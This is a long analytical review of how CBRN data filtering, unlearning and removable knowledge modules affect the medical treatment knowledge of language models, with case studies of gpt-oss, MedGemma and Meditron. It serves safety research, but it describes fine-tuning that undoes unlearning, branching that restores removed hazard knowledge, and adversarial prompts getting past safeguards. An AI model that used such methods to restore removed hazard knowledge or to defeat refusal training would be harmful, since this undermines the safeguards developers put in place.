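The filtered model probably didn't need to relearn all the medical knowledge it had lost to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text. Its loss was only 0.21 higher before fine-tuning, so the gap was small. Fine-tuning also taught it the layout and vocabulary of research papers, while the unfiltered model that set the target got no such training. The filtered model could therefore close the gap partly by learning how papers are written.

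An appendix to *DETER* supports this reading. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned models of up to 521 million parameters until they matched the unfiltered model on PubMed, then tested them again on medical questions. Before fine-tuning, the largest document-filtered model's loss on those questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. Afterwards it was 1.54 higher. Assuming the usual natural-logarithm units, the filtered model then gave each token of a correct answer only about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. Some of the increase may be a general effect of fine-tuning on research papers, as loss on non-medical questions also rose slightly, but the results show no sign that the model was relearning the medical answers.

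Fine-tuning undid the unlearning. In the model that had been through both document filtering and RMU, extra loss on medical questions fell from 5.35 to 1.63, close to the level of the model that had only been filtered. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar contrast between filtering and circuit-breaking.

### What a developer would have to put back

A company that builds a medical model on a filtered base could easily misread numbers like these. Its model would start to sound medical after very little fine-tuning, and its loss on unseen medical text would look good well before the model could answer the questions affected by the filter. The company would have to test directly for the missing facts.

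Fine-tuning on the right text does seem to supply the missing knowledge. The best evidence comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained 800-million-parameter models on about 16 billion tokens of general text, leaving out virology and three other specialised subjects, then continued training separate copies on one subject each. About 40 million tokens were available per subject, equal to 0.25% of the general text. Each copy predicted its subject about as well as a model that had seen the same material from the start, so the order of training made little difference, at least at this size.

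Forty million tokens is 400 times what the document-filtered model in *DETER* needed to match its target on PubMed, and it is probably a more realistic guide to how much training a model needs to learn a subject. A company that can afford to fine-tune a model at all can still afford this. Finding the text may be harder. A general collection of medical papers will contain little about nerve agents or botulism, so the developer would have to know that these subjects were missing and look for them. The guidance is mostly public, and there isn't much of it. None of these experiments shows whether a few hundred pages would be enough for a model that already knows the rest of medicine.

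Suppression would make the job harder if a maker of base models adopted it. It would also do more harm than filtering when a document is chosen by mistake. Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to catch nearly all medical documents, and fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. They were much stricter in choosing documents for suppression, but about 6% of those still weren't medical by their labels. If the method were used on hazardous knowledge, a guide to treating anthrax could be chosen by mistake. A filter would only keep the guide out of the training data, whereas suppression would train the model to get its contents wrong.

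### Where medicine is a poor stand-in

These experiments remove far more than a weapons filter does. They take out drugs, physiology and clinical reasoning together, so the model has no related knowledge to reason from when asked about botulism. A model with a CBRN filter would still know about intensive care and pesticide poisoning, so it would almost certainly answer questions about antidotes better than Rathi and Radford's models answered questions about botulism. But its narrower gap would also be easier to miss, because its other medical answers would look fine.

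The damage to biology is a closer parallel to what might happen to response knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford found only a slight drop on multiple-choice questions. Glarou and Jaggi used a more sensitive measure, the probability of the correct answer, and found that document filtering raised loss on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones. They also tested prediction on biology preprints, and grouped subjects close to medicine, such as pharmacology and toxicology, separately. When they added suppression to filtering, prediction worsened more on that group than on the other biology tests at every model size. The harm therefore seems to increase with closeness to the filter's target, and a page on treating nerve agent poisoning is closer to a weapons filter's target than most of biology is to medicine.

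The largest model in either experiment has 1.8 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial medical system, so it is uncertain whether larger models would lose more or less knowledge. Filtering removed more as models grew, and if that continues, larger models could lose more response knowledge too. But Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that very capable models could learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. That would make hazard knowledge harder to remove, but it would also help preserve the response knowledge doctors need.

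The tests also differ greatly from patient care. They cover exam questions, text prediction and short answers to consumer questions. A model could do well on all of them and still give a poor answer about how much more atropine to give a patient who is still wheezing.

### Removable modules and expert branches

The developer of a base model could avoid some of these repairs by offering one version with the sensitive knowledge and another without it. With ordinary filtering, the developer would have to pay for a separate training run for each version. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the research company AE Studio, worked with collaborators at Anthropic to develop a cheaper method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

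A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM places small extra blocks, or modules, beside the main one, with a module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is the sum of whatever is switched on:

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the input to the layer, Eᵢ is the i-th block, and mᵢ is 1 if that block is on and 0 if it is off. The main block is always on. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is also on and learns from it. The main block learns from such papers only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an account for general readers, describes the rest of the model as frozen during this training, but in the 800-million-parameter experiment it was frozen for about half of the specialised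 batches. After training, the developer can delete the module or leave it on for trusted users.

The experiment had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code, so a single training run yields 2⁴, or 16, versions. Roland and colleagues scored each version by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a subject equally well, so 1 means no loss and 0 means complete removal. GRAM came close to separately filtered models on both the subjects it kept and the ones it removed. Its results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though at the larger sizes they tested only the version that kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

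GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With labels on only half of the training text, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lose, and GRAM scored 0.60. This is probably because a module that has specialised in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. That helps security but could hurt response knowledge. Advice on caring for Ebola patients might also collect in the module because it resembles other virology text, and the public version would then lose it.

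Branching is a simpler way to get two versions. The developer trains a model on filtered data, then continues training a copy on the removed material. The public gets the filtered model, and approved users get the expert copy. Roland and colleagues tested branching as an alternative to GRAM and used it to restore virology to a model trained without it. Rathi and Radford also recommend branching, arguing that a developer could put dual-use material back fairly cheaply. Their evidence is indirect because they did not retrain a filtered model as an expert. They found that starting to filter 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective, which shows that early exposure has a lasting effect.

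GRAM and branching would suit different medical vendors. GRAM works only if the base developer builds it in from the start. A vendor renting such a model could ask for the virology module, which holds knowledge the model learned alongside everything else. If its product covered both infections and radiation injuries, it could ask for several modules at once. Roland and colleagues found that virology performance held steady with all four GRAM modules on. Branching can also use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that several versions of a model can share, but the adapters interfered with each other when they ran together.

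The developer of an open-weight model would probably delete the modules before release, so a vendor that downloads the model couldn't switch them on. The vendor could still train its own branch and, unlike a GRAM customer or a user of the developer's expert copy, choose what goes into it. The virology module was trained on papers in Europe PMC, a general repository of biomedical research, so switching it on would restore any hazard knowledge in those papers along with the treatment advice. A vendor could train its branch only on treatment guidelines, poison-centre sheets and case reports. That model might not need the identity checks that an expert copy would, since it would contain little that a hospital library doesn't.

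Clinicians can't get any of this through GRAM today. Anthropic says it has not used the method in any production model, including Claude, and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues measured only text prediction, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They also concede that it may be impossible to cleanly separate two abilities that overlap heavily. For response knowledge, much would depend on how carefully someone labelled the documents.

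### Keeping medicine and forgetting the rest

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They specify what a finished model should keep and try to make it forget everything else. For a medical model, the material to keep is MedInstruct-52k, a set of medical instructions with answers, and the model trains on it normally. At the same time, the model generates text, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards chance. When a later question produces predictions close to chance, the system returns a fixed refusal.

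The method made a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model much harder to misuse. Adversarial prompts got past its safeguards between 26% and 29% of the time before the procedure and at most 0.3% of the time afterwards. The model's average score on four medical multiple-choice tests fell from 50.6% to 47.5%. Ordinary medical fine-tuning on the same data gave 48.0%, so the forgetting itself seems to account for little of the drop.

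As with HealthBench and MMLU, a loss in toxicology could easily go unnoticed in the average. If 1% of the questions were about poisoning and the model's score on them fell from 48% to 25%, the average would drop by less than a quarter of a point. Sasaki and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade free-text answers, including those to 216 instructions written by clinicians. If two of those instructions were about poisoning and their scores fell from 4 out of 5 to 1, the mean would drop by 0.03, no more than many of the differences between methods in their results.

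This loss is quite plausible, because the procedure protects only knowledge that the 52,000 examples cover or resemble. The model kept its performance on a separate set of patient questions, so it retains more than the exact examples. But those were ordinary patient questions, and questions about pralidoxime may be too different from them for that knowledge to be protected. The fixed refusal would at least make some of the gaps visible. A developer could ask the model a few hundred questions about antidotes and isolation before and after the procedure, and count how many it no longer answers.

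## gpt-oss: a filtered base model and the medical models built on it

The models in the experiments so far are too weak for clinical use. The gpt-oss models are a more practical case. OpenAI filtered their training data for CBRN material and released the weights in August 2025, and researchers have since built medical models on them. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to anyone else. The medical versions discussed below are all built on gpt-oss-20b.

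### What OpenAI removed, and what it hasn't disclosed

OpenAI's model card describes the filter in one sentence. The company reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, to remove harmful content before training, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In a companion OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the company also cut the amount of training text from several biology datasets by about half.

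A filter can remove every page on a narrow topic. Downsampling thins out a whole collection, which mainly threatens facts that were already rare. Suppose that OpenAI dropped whole documents at random, and that a fact appeared in n of them and nowhere else. The chance of losing every copy would be

P(lost) = (1/2)ⁿ

That is 50% for a fact in one document, 12.5% for a fact in three, and about 0.1% for a fact in ten. As with filtering, details about the newest nerve agents are more at risk than details about the use of atropine. The real risk is probably lower, because other web pages may repeat the same fact. OpenAI may also have kept every document and repeated each one fewer times.

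OpenAI doesn't say how the filter works or what share or kinds of documents it removed. It doesn't name the biology datasets either, so outsiders can't tell whether they included clinical literature. It also didn't release an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues published most of this information for their much weaker models. There are reasons to keep a blocklist private, but disclosing the share of documents removed seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

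The models may also have regained some biology knowledge after the initial training. OpenAI went on to train them on problems in coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, and the model card doesn't say whether the filter covered that material.

### Health scores and obscure facts

OpenAI tested both models on HealthBench at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how long a model reasons before answering. It also tested them on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, and on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions on many subjects. The models had no web access for SimpleQA.

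| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, low effort | 53.0 | 40.4 |
| HealthBench, medium effort | 55.9 | 41.8 |
| HealthBench, high effort | 57.6 | 42.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, high effort | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| SimpleQA, answered correctly | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| SimpleQA, answered wrongly | 78.2% | 91.4% |

OpenAI says the larger model nearly matched o3, one of its best closed models at the time, on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard. It also says the model did much better than GPT-4o and o4-mini, a smaller closed reasoning model.

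GPT-4o's training data went through the same CBRN filters, but it scored far lower than gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench, so something other than the filter must account for most of the variation in scores. OpenAI did not apply the same downsampling to o4-mini, and gpt-oss-120b still beat it. Halving the biology data therefore did no visible harm to health answers in general, though the average would hide a loss confined to nerve agents. The two gpt-oss models had the same filter but scored 15 points apart, which shows that size has a much larger effect than the filter.

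The SimpleQA results may matter more to a doctor. The smaller model answered about 98% of the questions and got most of them wrong. OpenAI says this is expected because smaller models know less about the world and make up more answers. A CBRN filter is most likely to remove obscure facts, which a 20-billion-parameter model may well lack even without a filter. If a medical model built on gpt-oss-20b invents a dose of botulism antitoxin, the filter is only one possible cause.

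### Biology scores without further training

If the filter removed much hazard knowledge, gpt-oss should do worse on WMDP than similar models without a filter. The best published figures come from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares one of Meta's coding models with three other open-weight models. Meta tested gpt-oss-120b as released, at high reasoning effort.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Chem |
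|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |

The comparison is imperfect because the Llama and Qwen models may also have had filters. If they did not, the scores give no evidence that the filter made gpt-oss score lower than those models.

OpenAI's own tests had similar results. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. On a new test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the released gpt-oss did significantly better than all three.

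The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. This shows that the refusal training works on plainly dangerous questions, but OpenAI doesn't report whether the model also refuses doctors who ask how to treat patients exposed to the same agents.

### Did the filter spare medicine, or remove very little?

A filtered model may score well on health questions because the filter was precise, removing text about weapons but not medicine, or because it removed very little of anything. Either filter could leave HealthBench scores high, so those scores can't show which explanation is right. Tests of hazard knowledge are more useful, since a precise and effective filter should have lowered scores on them.

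The WMDP-Bio result puts a limit on how much it could have lowered them. Guessing gives 25%, so gpt-oss-120b beats guessing by 61.3 points, and a perfect model would beat it by 75. Even if an unfiltered gpt-oss would have answered every question correctly, the filter can have removed at most

(75 − 61.3) / 75 ≈ 18%

of the margin over guessing. The weak filter in Deep Ignorance removed half of the margin on its stricter version of the test. Because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, it might be fairer to measure from there, but the limit only rises to about 25%. For chemistry it is 36%, which is too loose to rule out a substantial effect. However, a loss anywhere near that size would mean that an unfiltered gpt-oss would have scored close to 100%, and neither of the other models in Meta's table reached 77%.

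gpt-oss could score high even if it has lost some knowledge. At high effort, it reasons at length before answering and may be able to rule out wrong options using ordinary biology. Elimination would not give it the right dose of pralidoxime if it had no options to choose from. Some of the questions may also have been in the training data, since Li and colleagues published WMDP in March 2024 and the models' knowledge cutoff is June 2024.

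Virology test results are another reason to think the filter removed very little. A biosecurity filter should catch much of the writing about viruses, and a model trained without that writing should do badly on virology questions. The usual test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers problems with complex laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scores 43.8%. On an earlier version of the test with 350 questions, OpenAI found that every model it tested beat the average human score of 40%. This result would be surprising for gpt-oss if the filter had removed most virology text.

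The argument works well against a broad filter but less well against a narrow one. Papers on harmless viruses also explain why cells die in a dish or why a test gives no signal, so a model could do well on the VCT after losing every document about biological weapons. The score suggests that general virology survived. That is encouraging for medicine, because clinical writing about viruses has no more to do with weapons than the laboratory work the VCT covers.

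Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also compared gpt-oss more directly with o4-mini, after training both to stop refusing. gpt-oss did not fall behind in biology. Since the two models have similar general abilities, this suggests that downsampling did not do much damage. They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Wallace and colleagues say that o4-mini did not have the same downsampling, but they don't say whether its data went through the CBRN filter. OpenAI already had that filter from GPT-4o and may well have used it for o4-mini too, in which case the comparison would not measure the filter's effect. Halving the biology data is also a mild change. Under the earlier rule of thumb, with the same invented exponent of 0.05, halving the compute would raise prediction error by about 3.5%. If halving the data has a similar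 effect, the tests might not detect it.

Wallace and colleagues also did not train the model on the documents the filter had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so might have further improved its performance in biology.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the filter removed little of the knowledge these tests measure. The filter may have been narrow, like O'Brien and colleagues' version with the 0.5 threshold, which would leave most medical text in place. A hospital can therefore be fairly confident that gpt-oss kept its general knowledge of biology and infectious disease. It has much less reason to be confident about the model's knowledge of uncommon antidotes or the newest nerve agents, because no published test covers them separately.

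### MedGPT-oss

*MEDGPT-OSS* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, March 2026) describes the most ambitious medical model built on gpt-oss. The team joined gpt-oss-20b to an image-reading component so that it could interpret X-rays and pathology slides. They trained it on about 19 million image-text pairs, then on several million questions and instructions.

The text matters most for response knowledge. They list about 5.3 million text-only training examples, about 3.8 million of them medical. Two collections of medical questions with worked reasoning make up more than 85% of the medical examples. The rest include exam questions from India and the United States, patient-doctor conversations, and 47,441 question-and-answer pairs from websites of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Another set is MedInstruct-52k, which Sasaki and colleagues also used.

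None of the sets is specifically about poisoning or dangerous infections. They almost certainly include some relevant material, because organophosphate poisoning is a standard exam topic and the NIH pages may cover botulism or anthrax, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much.

Their tests don't fill this gap. They cover medical images, X-ray reports, matching patients to clinical trials, and six sets of text questions. One text set, MMLU-Med, combines seven subjects from MMLU, including clinical knowledge and professional medicine. Like the averages in Deep Ignorance, it leaves out virology, the subject closest to what the filter removes.

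The effect of the medical training is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues compared their model with other medical models but not with gpt-oss-20b itself. Their model scored 72.6% on MMLU-Med, while OpenAI reports 85.3% for gpt-oss-20b on the whole of MMLU at high effort. These scores aren't directly comparable, because they cover different questions and Zhang and colleagues marked any badly formatted answer as wrong. Still, the gap of nearly 13 points raises the possibility that the medical training made the model lose some knowledge. Running the original model through the same tests would show whether it did.

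Zhang and colleagues say they chose gpt-oss for its strong results in clinical reasoning. They describe their model as a foundation for research, not a finished clinical tool, and list invented findings, omissions and biases in the training data among its limitations. They do not mention that OpenAI filtered the base model, so someone who downloads MedGPT-oss would have to read the base model's card to learn of the filter.

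### The on-device study and a public fine-tune

In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked whether models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers could help with diagnosis. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1,895 cases from Eurorad, a library of radiology case reports. Each case came with an explanation of how to reach the diagnosis from the patient's history and scans.

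Munim and colleagues produced those explanations by giving gpt-oss-120b the case and the original radiologist's discussion. This was a sensible way to teach a style of reasoning, since the two models share a format. But both models had the same filter, so the larger one could pass on a fact the filter had removed only if that fact appeared in the case or the discussion.

The fine-tuned model then diagnosed 207 newer cases by choosing from a list. Its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 80.7% for the original, a difference of 12 cases. Some of the improvement may not have come from the training, because Munim and colleagues took a majority vote over 13 answers from the fine-tuned model but three from the original.

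Poisoning is unlikely to come up much in either the training or the test. A radiology collection is weighted towards conditions that show up on scans, and a poisoned patient who needs atropine needs it well before any scan. The test also covered only diagnosis. On a separate set of eye questions, the original gpt-oss-20b scored 79.5% on diagnosis but 60.4% on management, and every other model in the study also scored lower on management. If that pattern holds in toxicology, a good diagnostic score would be a poor guide to whether a model knows the treatment.

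Munim and colleagues do not discuss the filtering of the base model in their main text either. Their project is otherwise unusually open, with the training data, code and weights all available online.

Smaller projects disclose much less. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, blanar's *Model Card for gpt-oss-20b-medical-reasoner-2* describes a version of gpt-oss-20b trained on II-Medical-Reasoning-SFT. That dataset appears to be closely related to the largest text collection in MedGPT-oss. The card gives no test results, doesn't mention the filter, and includes a sample question that isn't medical. The training software generated most of the card, so the omissions are probably not deliberate, but a clinician would learn almost nothing from it about the model's strengths or gaps. Hugging Face listed 542 fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-20b, but it isn't clear how many are medical.

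### How much toxicology could these training sets contain?

Even if OpenAI's filter did remove some response knowledge, medical fine-tuning may have put it back. Nobody has published a count of the toxicology in these training sets, but a rough estimate shows whether this is plausible. The calculation is

toxicology tokens = examples × tokens per example × share about toxicology

The number of examples is published, but their average length and the share of text about nerve agents or organophosphates are assumptions. For MedGPT-oss, the estimate uses 500 tokens per example, which is close to the middle of the range that Munim and colleagues accepted for their explanations (200–600 words, or very roughly 270–800 tokens). The true average could be much higher or lower because MedGPT-oss includes both short exam questions and long worked solutions. The estimate also assumes that 1% of the text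 is about poisoning of any kind, and that one-fiftieth of that concerns nerve agents or organophosphates. Most of the other text about poisoning would cover overdoses, alcohol, carbon monoxide and other everyday causes.

The table applies the same shares to the explanations in the on-device study, at 400 words each. It also includes 9 billion tokens of biomedical text that Zhang and colleagues used in a preliminary comparison of image-reading components. They don't list this text among the training sets for the final model.

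| Training text | Total tokens | Toxicology (assumed 1%) | Nerve agents and organophosphates (assumed 1/50 of toxicology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device study | 1.0 million | 10,000 | 200 |
| MedGPT-oss, medical text | 1.9 billion | 19 million | 380,000 |
| Biomedical text in the preliminary comparison | 9 billion | 90 million | 1.8 million |

The on-device study's 200 tokens, less than half of one explanation, clearly couldn't repair a gap in this area. MedGPT-oss is more promising. Its 380,000 tokens would come to about 285,000 words. Roland and colleagues needed about 40 million tokens to teach a small model an entire missing subject, but gpt-oss already has a great deal of medical knowledge and would need only the missing details.

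The result depends directly on the assumed shares. If only 0.1% of the text were about poisoning, MedGPT-oss would have 38,000 tokens, or about 28,500 words, on nerve agents and organophosphates. That might still be enough if the text were a set of treatment guidelines, but it would be mostly exam questions, which typically cover which drug to give first rather than what to do when the patient is still wheezing after the third dose.

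Much of the text is also repetitive. MedGPT-oss's training data includes MedQA, a set of worked reasoning for MedQA questions, and another set that also draws on exam questions. If each poisoning question appeared in ten versions, the 380,000 tokens would contain only about 38,000 tokens of distinct material. Repetition can help a model remember a fact, but it doesn't add new ones. Other language models wrote most of the worked reasoning, so any mistakes they made about antidotes would also be in the training data.

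A model may also fail to retain some of its training text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tested how often models could reproduce passages of 30 consecutive tokens from their medical training data. For gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuning raised the rate only from 1.70% to 3.05%. This understates how much the model learned, because a model can learn a fact without memorising the sentence that states it. Still, the small increase is a reason not to assume that a model trained on 380,000 tokens of text retains all the information in them.

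The estimate therefore shows that a large medical training set could plausibly contain enough text to fill a narrow gap, and that a small specialised one probably could not. It doesn't show that gpt-oss has such a gap, or that MedGPT-oss filled it. Anyone could search the public training sets for terms such as "pralidoxime" and "botulism antitoxin" and replace the assumed shares with real ones. Testing whether the medical training filled a gap would require asking gpt-oss-20b and MedGPT-oss the same questions about treatment, with the same settings.

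## MedGemma and Meditron: what medical developers disclose about upstream filters

OpenAI described its CBRN filter in only one sentence, but that is enough for a medical developer to know that gpt-oss went through one. Google is less clear about Gemma 3, the family of open-weight general models from which it made its medical model, MedGemma. It mentions safety filtering in its accounts of Gemma 3's data but doesn't say whether the filtering covered weapons.

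By contrast, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, built the medical models in *Fully Open Meditron* on general models whose training data is public. They also released their own data and code.

### How Google made MedGemma from Gemma 3

MedGemma comes in a 4-billion-parameter version that reads text and images, and two 27-billion-parameter versions, one of them text-only. Google describes three stages of training for the small model in its *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). It first retrained the image-reading component on more than 33 million medical images with captions, nearly all of them patches of tissue slides. It then continued training the language model on Gemma 3's original data with medical images mixed in. Finally, it post-trained the model on medical questions. The text-only model skipped the first two stages.

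Google added no medical text in the second stage because it considered Gemma 3's original data broad and large enough. If a filter had removed pages on botulism from that data, this stage would not have put them back.

Post-training used 198,527 questions from seven existing sets. About 92% came from MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams. A larger "teacher" model wrote another 200,000, using five randomly chosen questions from the same sets as examples each time. A model that imitates exam questions will probably write few about subjects the exams rarely cover.

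The teacher also supplied the answers. In this method, called distillation, the smaller model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. The smaller model could therefore learn the dose of pralidoxime from the teacher even if its earlier training left it out, but only if a question requires it. In its account of the training, Google doesn't name the teacher or describe how it filtered the teacher's data.

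Under the assumptions used earlier for MedGPT-oss, MedGemma's medical questions come to about 200 million tokens, of which about 40,000 would concern nerve agents or organophosphates, roughly a tenth of the estimate for MedGPT-oss.

Google tested the models on medical questions, images, X-ray reports and simulated consultations. The 27-billion-parameter text model scored 87.7% on MedQA, against 74.9% for Gemma 3, helped partly by extra computation at test time. On MedXpertQA, a harder set that Google kept out of training, it scored 25.7% against 15.7%. The small model also improved on most medical tests, but it fell from 77.8% to 70.8% on MMLU college biology. Some of that drop may be chance, since each MMLU subject has few questions, but medical training can weaken a model's knowledge of a neighbouring subject.

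Google also published a sample answer about a lung cancer patient, with an oncologist's comments. The oncologist approved of the drug the model chose but noted that the answer left out the dose. That would be a serious omission for a patient with nerve agent poisoning.

*Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) announced an update to the small model in January. The new data described in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) is mostly scans, tissue slides, skin photographs and laboratory reports. The model's MedQA score rose from 64.4% to 69.1%, while its score on PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, fell from 73.4% to 67.6%. Every version in Google's overview of the collection still uses Gemma 3, so what Google filtered from Gemma 3's data matters for all of them.

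### What Google filtered from Gemma 3's data

In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google lists six kinds of harmful content, then reports "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. The kind closest to weapons is dangerous or malicious content, which includes "instructing in harmful activities". A recipe for sarin clearly fits that description, but Google doesn't say whether it filtered for such recipes or how it would have treated a hospital's page on sarin.

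The model card is no more specific. In NVIDIA's copy, *Gemma 3 model*, Google says it filters out child sexual abuse material and certain personal and sensitive data, and adds only in general terms that it filters for quality and safety under its policies.

The wording may not be specific to Gemma 3, since Google used the same sentence about considerable safety filtering in *Gemma 2* (2024). In its safety section, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions careful "pre-processing and scrutiny" of the data, but the only filtering it specifies there is for personal and sensitive information. Google may have changed its filters or only rewritten the paragraph.

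Google tested Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge with multiple-choice questions and judged it to be low, but gave no scores. A filter could explain the low knowledge, but so could the models' small size, as with gpt-oss-20b. The 27-billion-parameter version answered only 10% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly.

A buyer can't infer much about what a model knows from whether its maker mentions a filter. OpenAI disclosed a CBRN filter for gpt-oss, yet the larger gpt-oss model scored high on WMDP-Bio. Google mentioned no CBRN filter and reported that its model had low knowledge. The two companies used different tests, so the results don't show which model knows more.

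O'Brien and colleagues found the Gemma 3 report's account of filtering imprecise, as they did other developers' accounts. Google lists broad categories of what it filtered but does not specify how it filtered them, how much it removed or how it judged the results.

MedGemma's own documents mostly leave out the filtering of Gemma 3's data. In the technical report's account of data and training, Google refers to Gemma 3's original data without mentioning that it filtered that data. The *MedGemma 1 model card* describes the data as "a large corpus of text and code data" and directs readers to Gemma 3's documents for the architecture. A developer who followed that reference would find the sentence about safety filtering, but would have no particular reason to look for it.

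The card also lists four categories of safety test, none of them about CBRN: child safety, content safety, representational harms and general medical harms. Google reports safe results for the first three by name but doesn't mention general medical harms there, the category that would cover recommending the wrong antidote.

### What outsiders can check in Meditron

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned five "fully open" general models, meaning the developers released the training data and code along with the weights. The largest was Apertus 70B, whose medical version is called Apertus-70B-MeditronFO. They also fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B for comparison with MedGemma.

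Someone who suspects a gap in the Apertus version can search the general model's training data for "pralidoxime" or "botulism antitoxin" to see which pages it includes. They can then search the medical data, add whatever is missing and repeat the fine-tuning. With MedGemma, they can only test the finished model. If it gets an antidote wrong, they can't tell whether Google filtered out the relevant pages, the model trained on them but didn't retain them, or nobody collected them.

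A model this open can still be filtered, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues don't describe what Apertus's developers removed. An outsider would have to check the data and code, and might find a filter that removed clinical text.

Their medical data comes from three sources: eight public sets of medical questions, 46,469 clinical practice guidelines from 16 institutions, and patient cases written by experts. They used a language model to write more questions and cases from each source, and this synthetic text makes up about 64% of the total. The guidelines are the most promising part for response knowledge, because doctors would expect official guidance to cover antidotes and isolation rules.

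However, gpt-oss-120b wrote the synthetic text, so a pipeline designed to be fully inspectable depends on a model whose CBRN filter outsiders can't inspect. This matters more for the invented patient cases, where gpt-oss had to rely on its own medical knowledge, than for the questions based on guidelines, where it was given the relevant text. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single teacher model brings in that model's biases, and suggest using fully open teachers in future.

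They did check the teacher's work. For questions with a known answer, gpt-oss could try up to eight times until its answer matched. But suppose that it knew nothing about a question and picked one of four options at random. The chance of at least one match would be

1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 90%

In reality, repeated attempts by the same model would resemble each other, so the figure would be lower. Still, the check can let through a correct choice with an invented explanation, and the medical model then learns from both. Four physicians reviewed the instructions given to the teacher, but they read only three sample questions and answers for each type of instruction.

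In that review, the physicians refined the rules against "controversial" and "outdated" content to protect treatments that are still standard where resources are scarce. Google's list of harmful content for Gemma 3 includes medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus, and a filter for that advice could easily remove such treatments by mistake.

### The HealthBench scores

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran all the models on HealthBench with a Qwen model as the judge, so the scores are comparable with each other but not with those OpenAI published for gpt-oss.

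| General model | Score before medical training | Medical version | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 43.7 | Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 31.0 | OLMo-2-32B-MeditronFO | 44.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 43.7 | EuroLLM-22B-MeditronFO | 46.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5 | Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO | 58.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5 | MedGemma 27B | 55.9 |

A hospital that chose the Apertus version over MedGemma would give up four points to be able to inspect the data, and would have to run a much larger model. Most of the difference comes from the general models. Apertus started almost 14 points behind Gemma 3, and the Meditron training made up much of that.

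On realistic conversations, MedGemma scored slightly below Gemma 3, the model Google built it from, but the same researchers found that it beat Gemma 3 by about 10 points on the MedQA exam questions. Google's medical training evidently helped more with exam questions than with realistic conversations.

### "Not reported" and "not applied"

A missing disclosure doesn't show that there was no filter. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) has a table of safety methods in which a tick means that a model's technical report mentions the method and a dash means only that the report doesn't mention it, so a developer with a dash may still have used the method.

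The word "safety" causes a similar difficulty. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) searched 55 technical reports for filters meant to reduce harm, using terms such as "toxic", "bias", "hate" and "stereotype". Much of this research has focused on those kinds of harm, so a developer that reports safety filtering may have removed only abusive text.

In the table below, "reported" means the general model's developer says it filtered for CBRN material. "Not reported" means the developer describes its filters without naming one for CBRN. "Not established" means it is unclear whether the developer has reported a CBRN filter.

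| Medical model | Base model | CBRN filter on the base model's data | Safety training added for the medical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT-oss | gpt-oss-20b | Reported | Not established |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Not reported | Gemma 3's post-training methods with medical data; no extra safety stage described |
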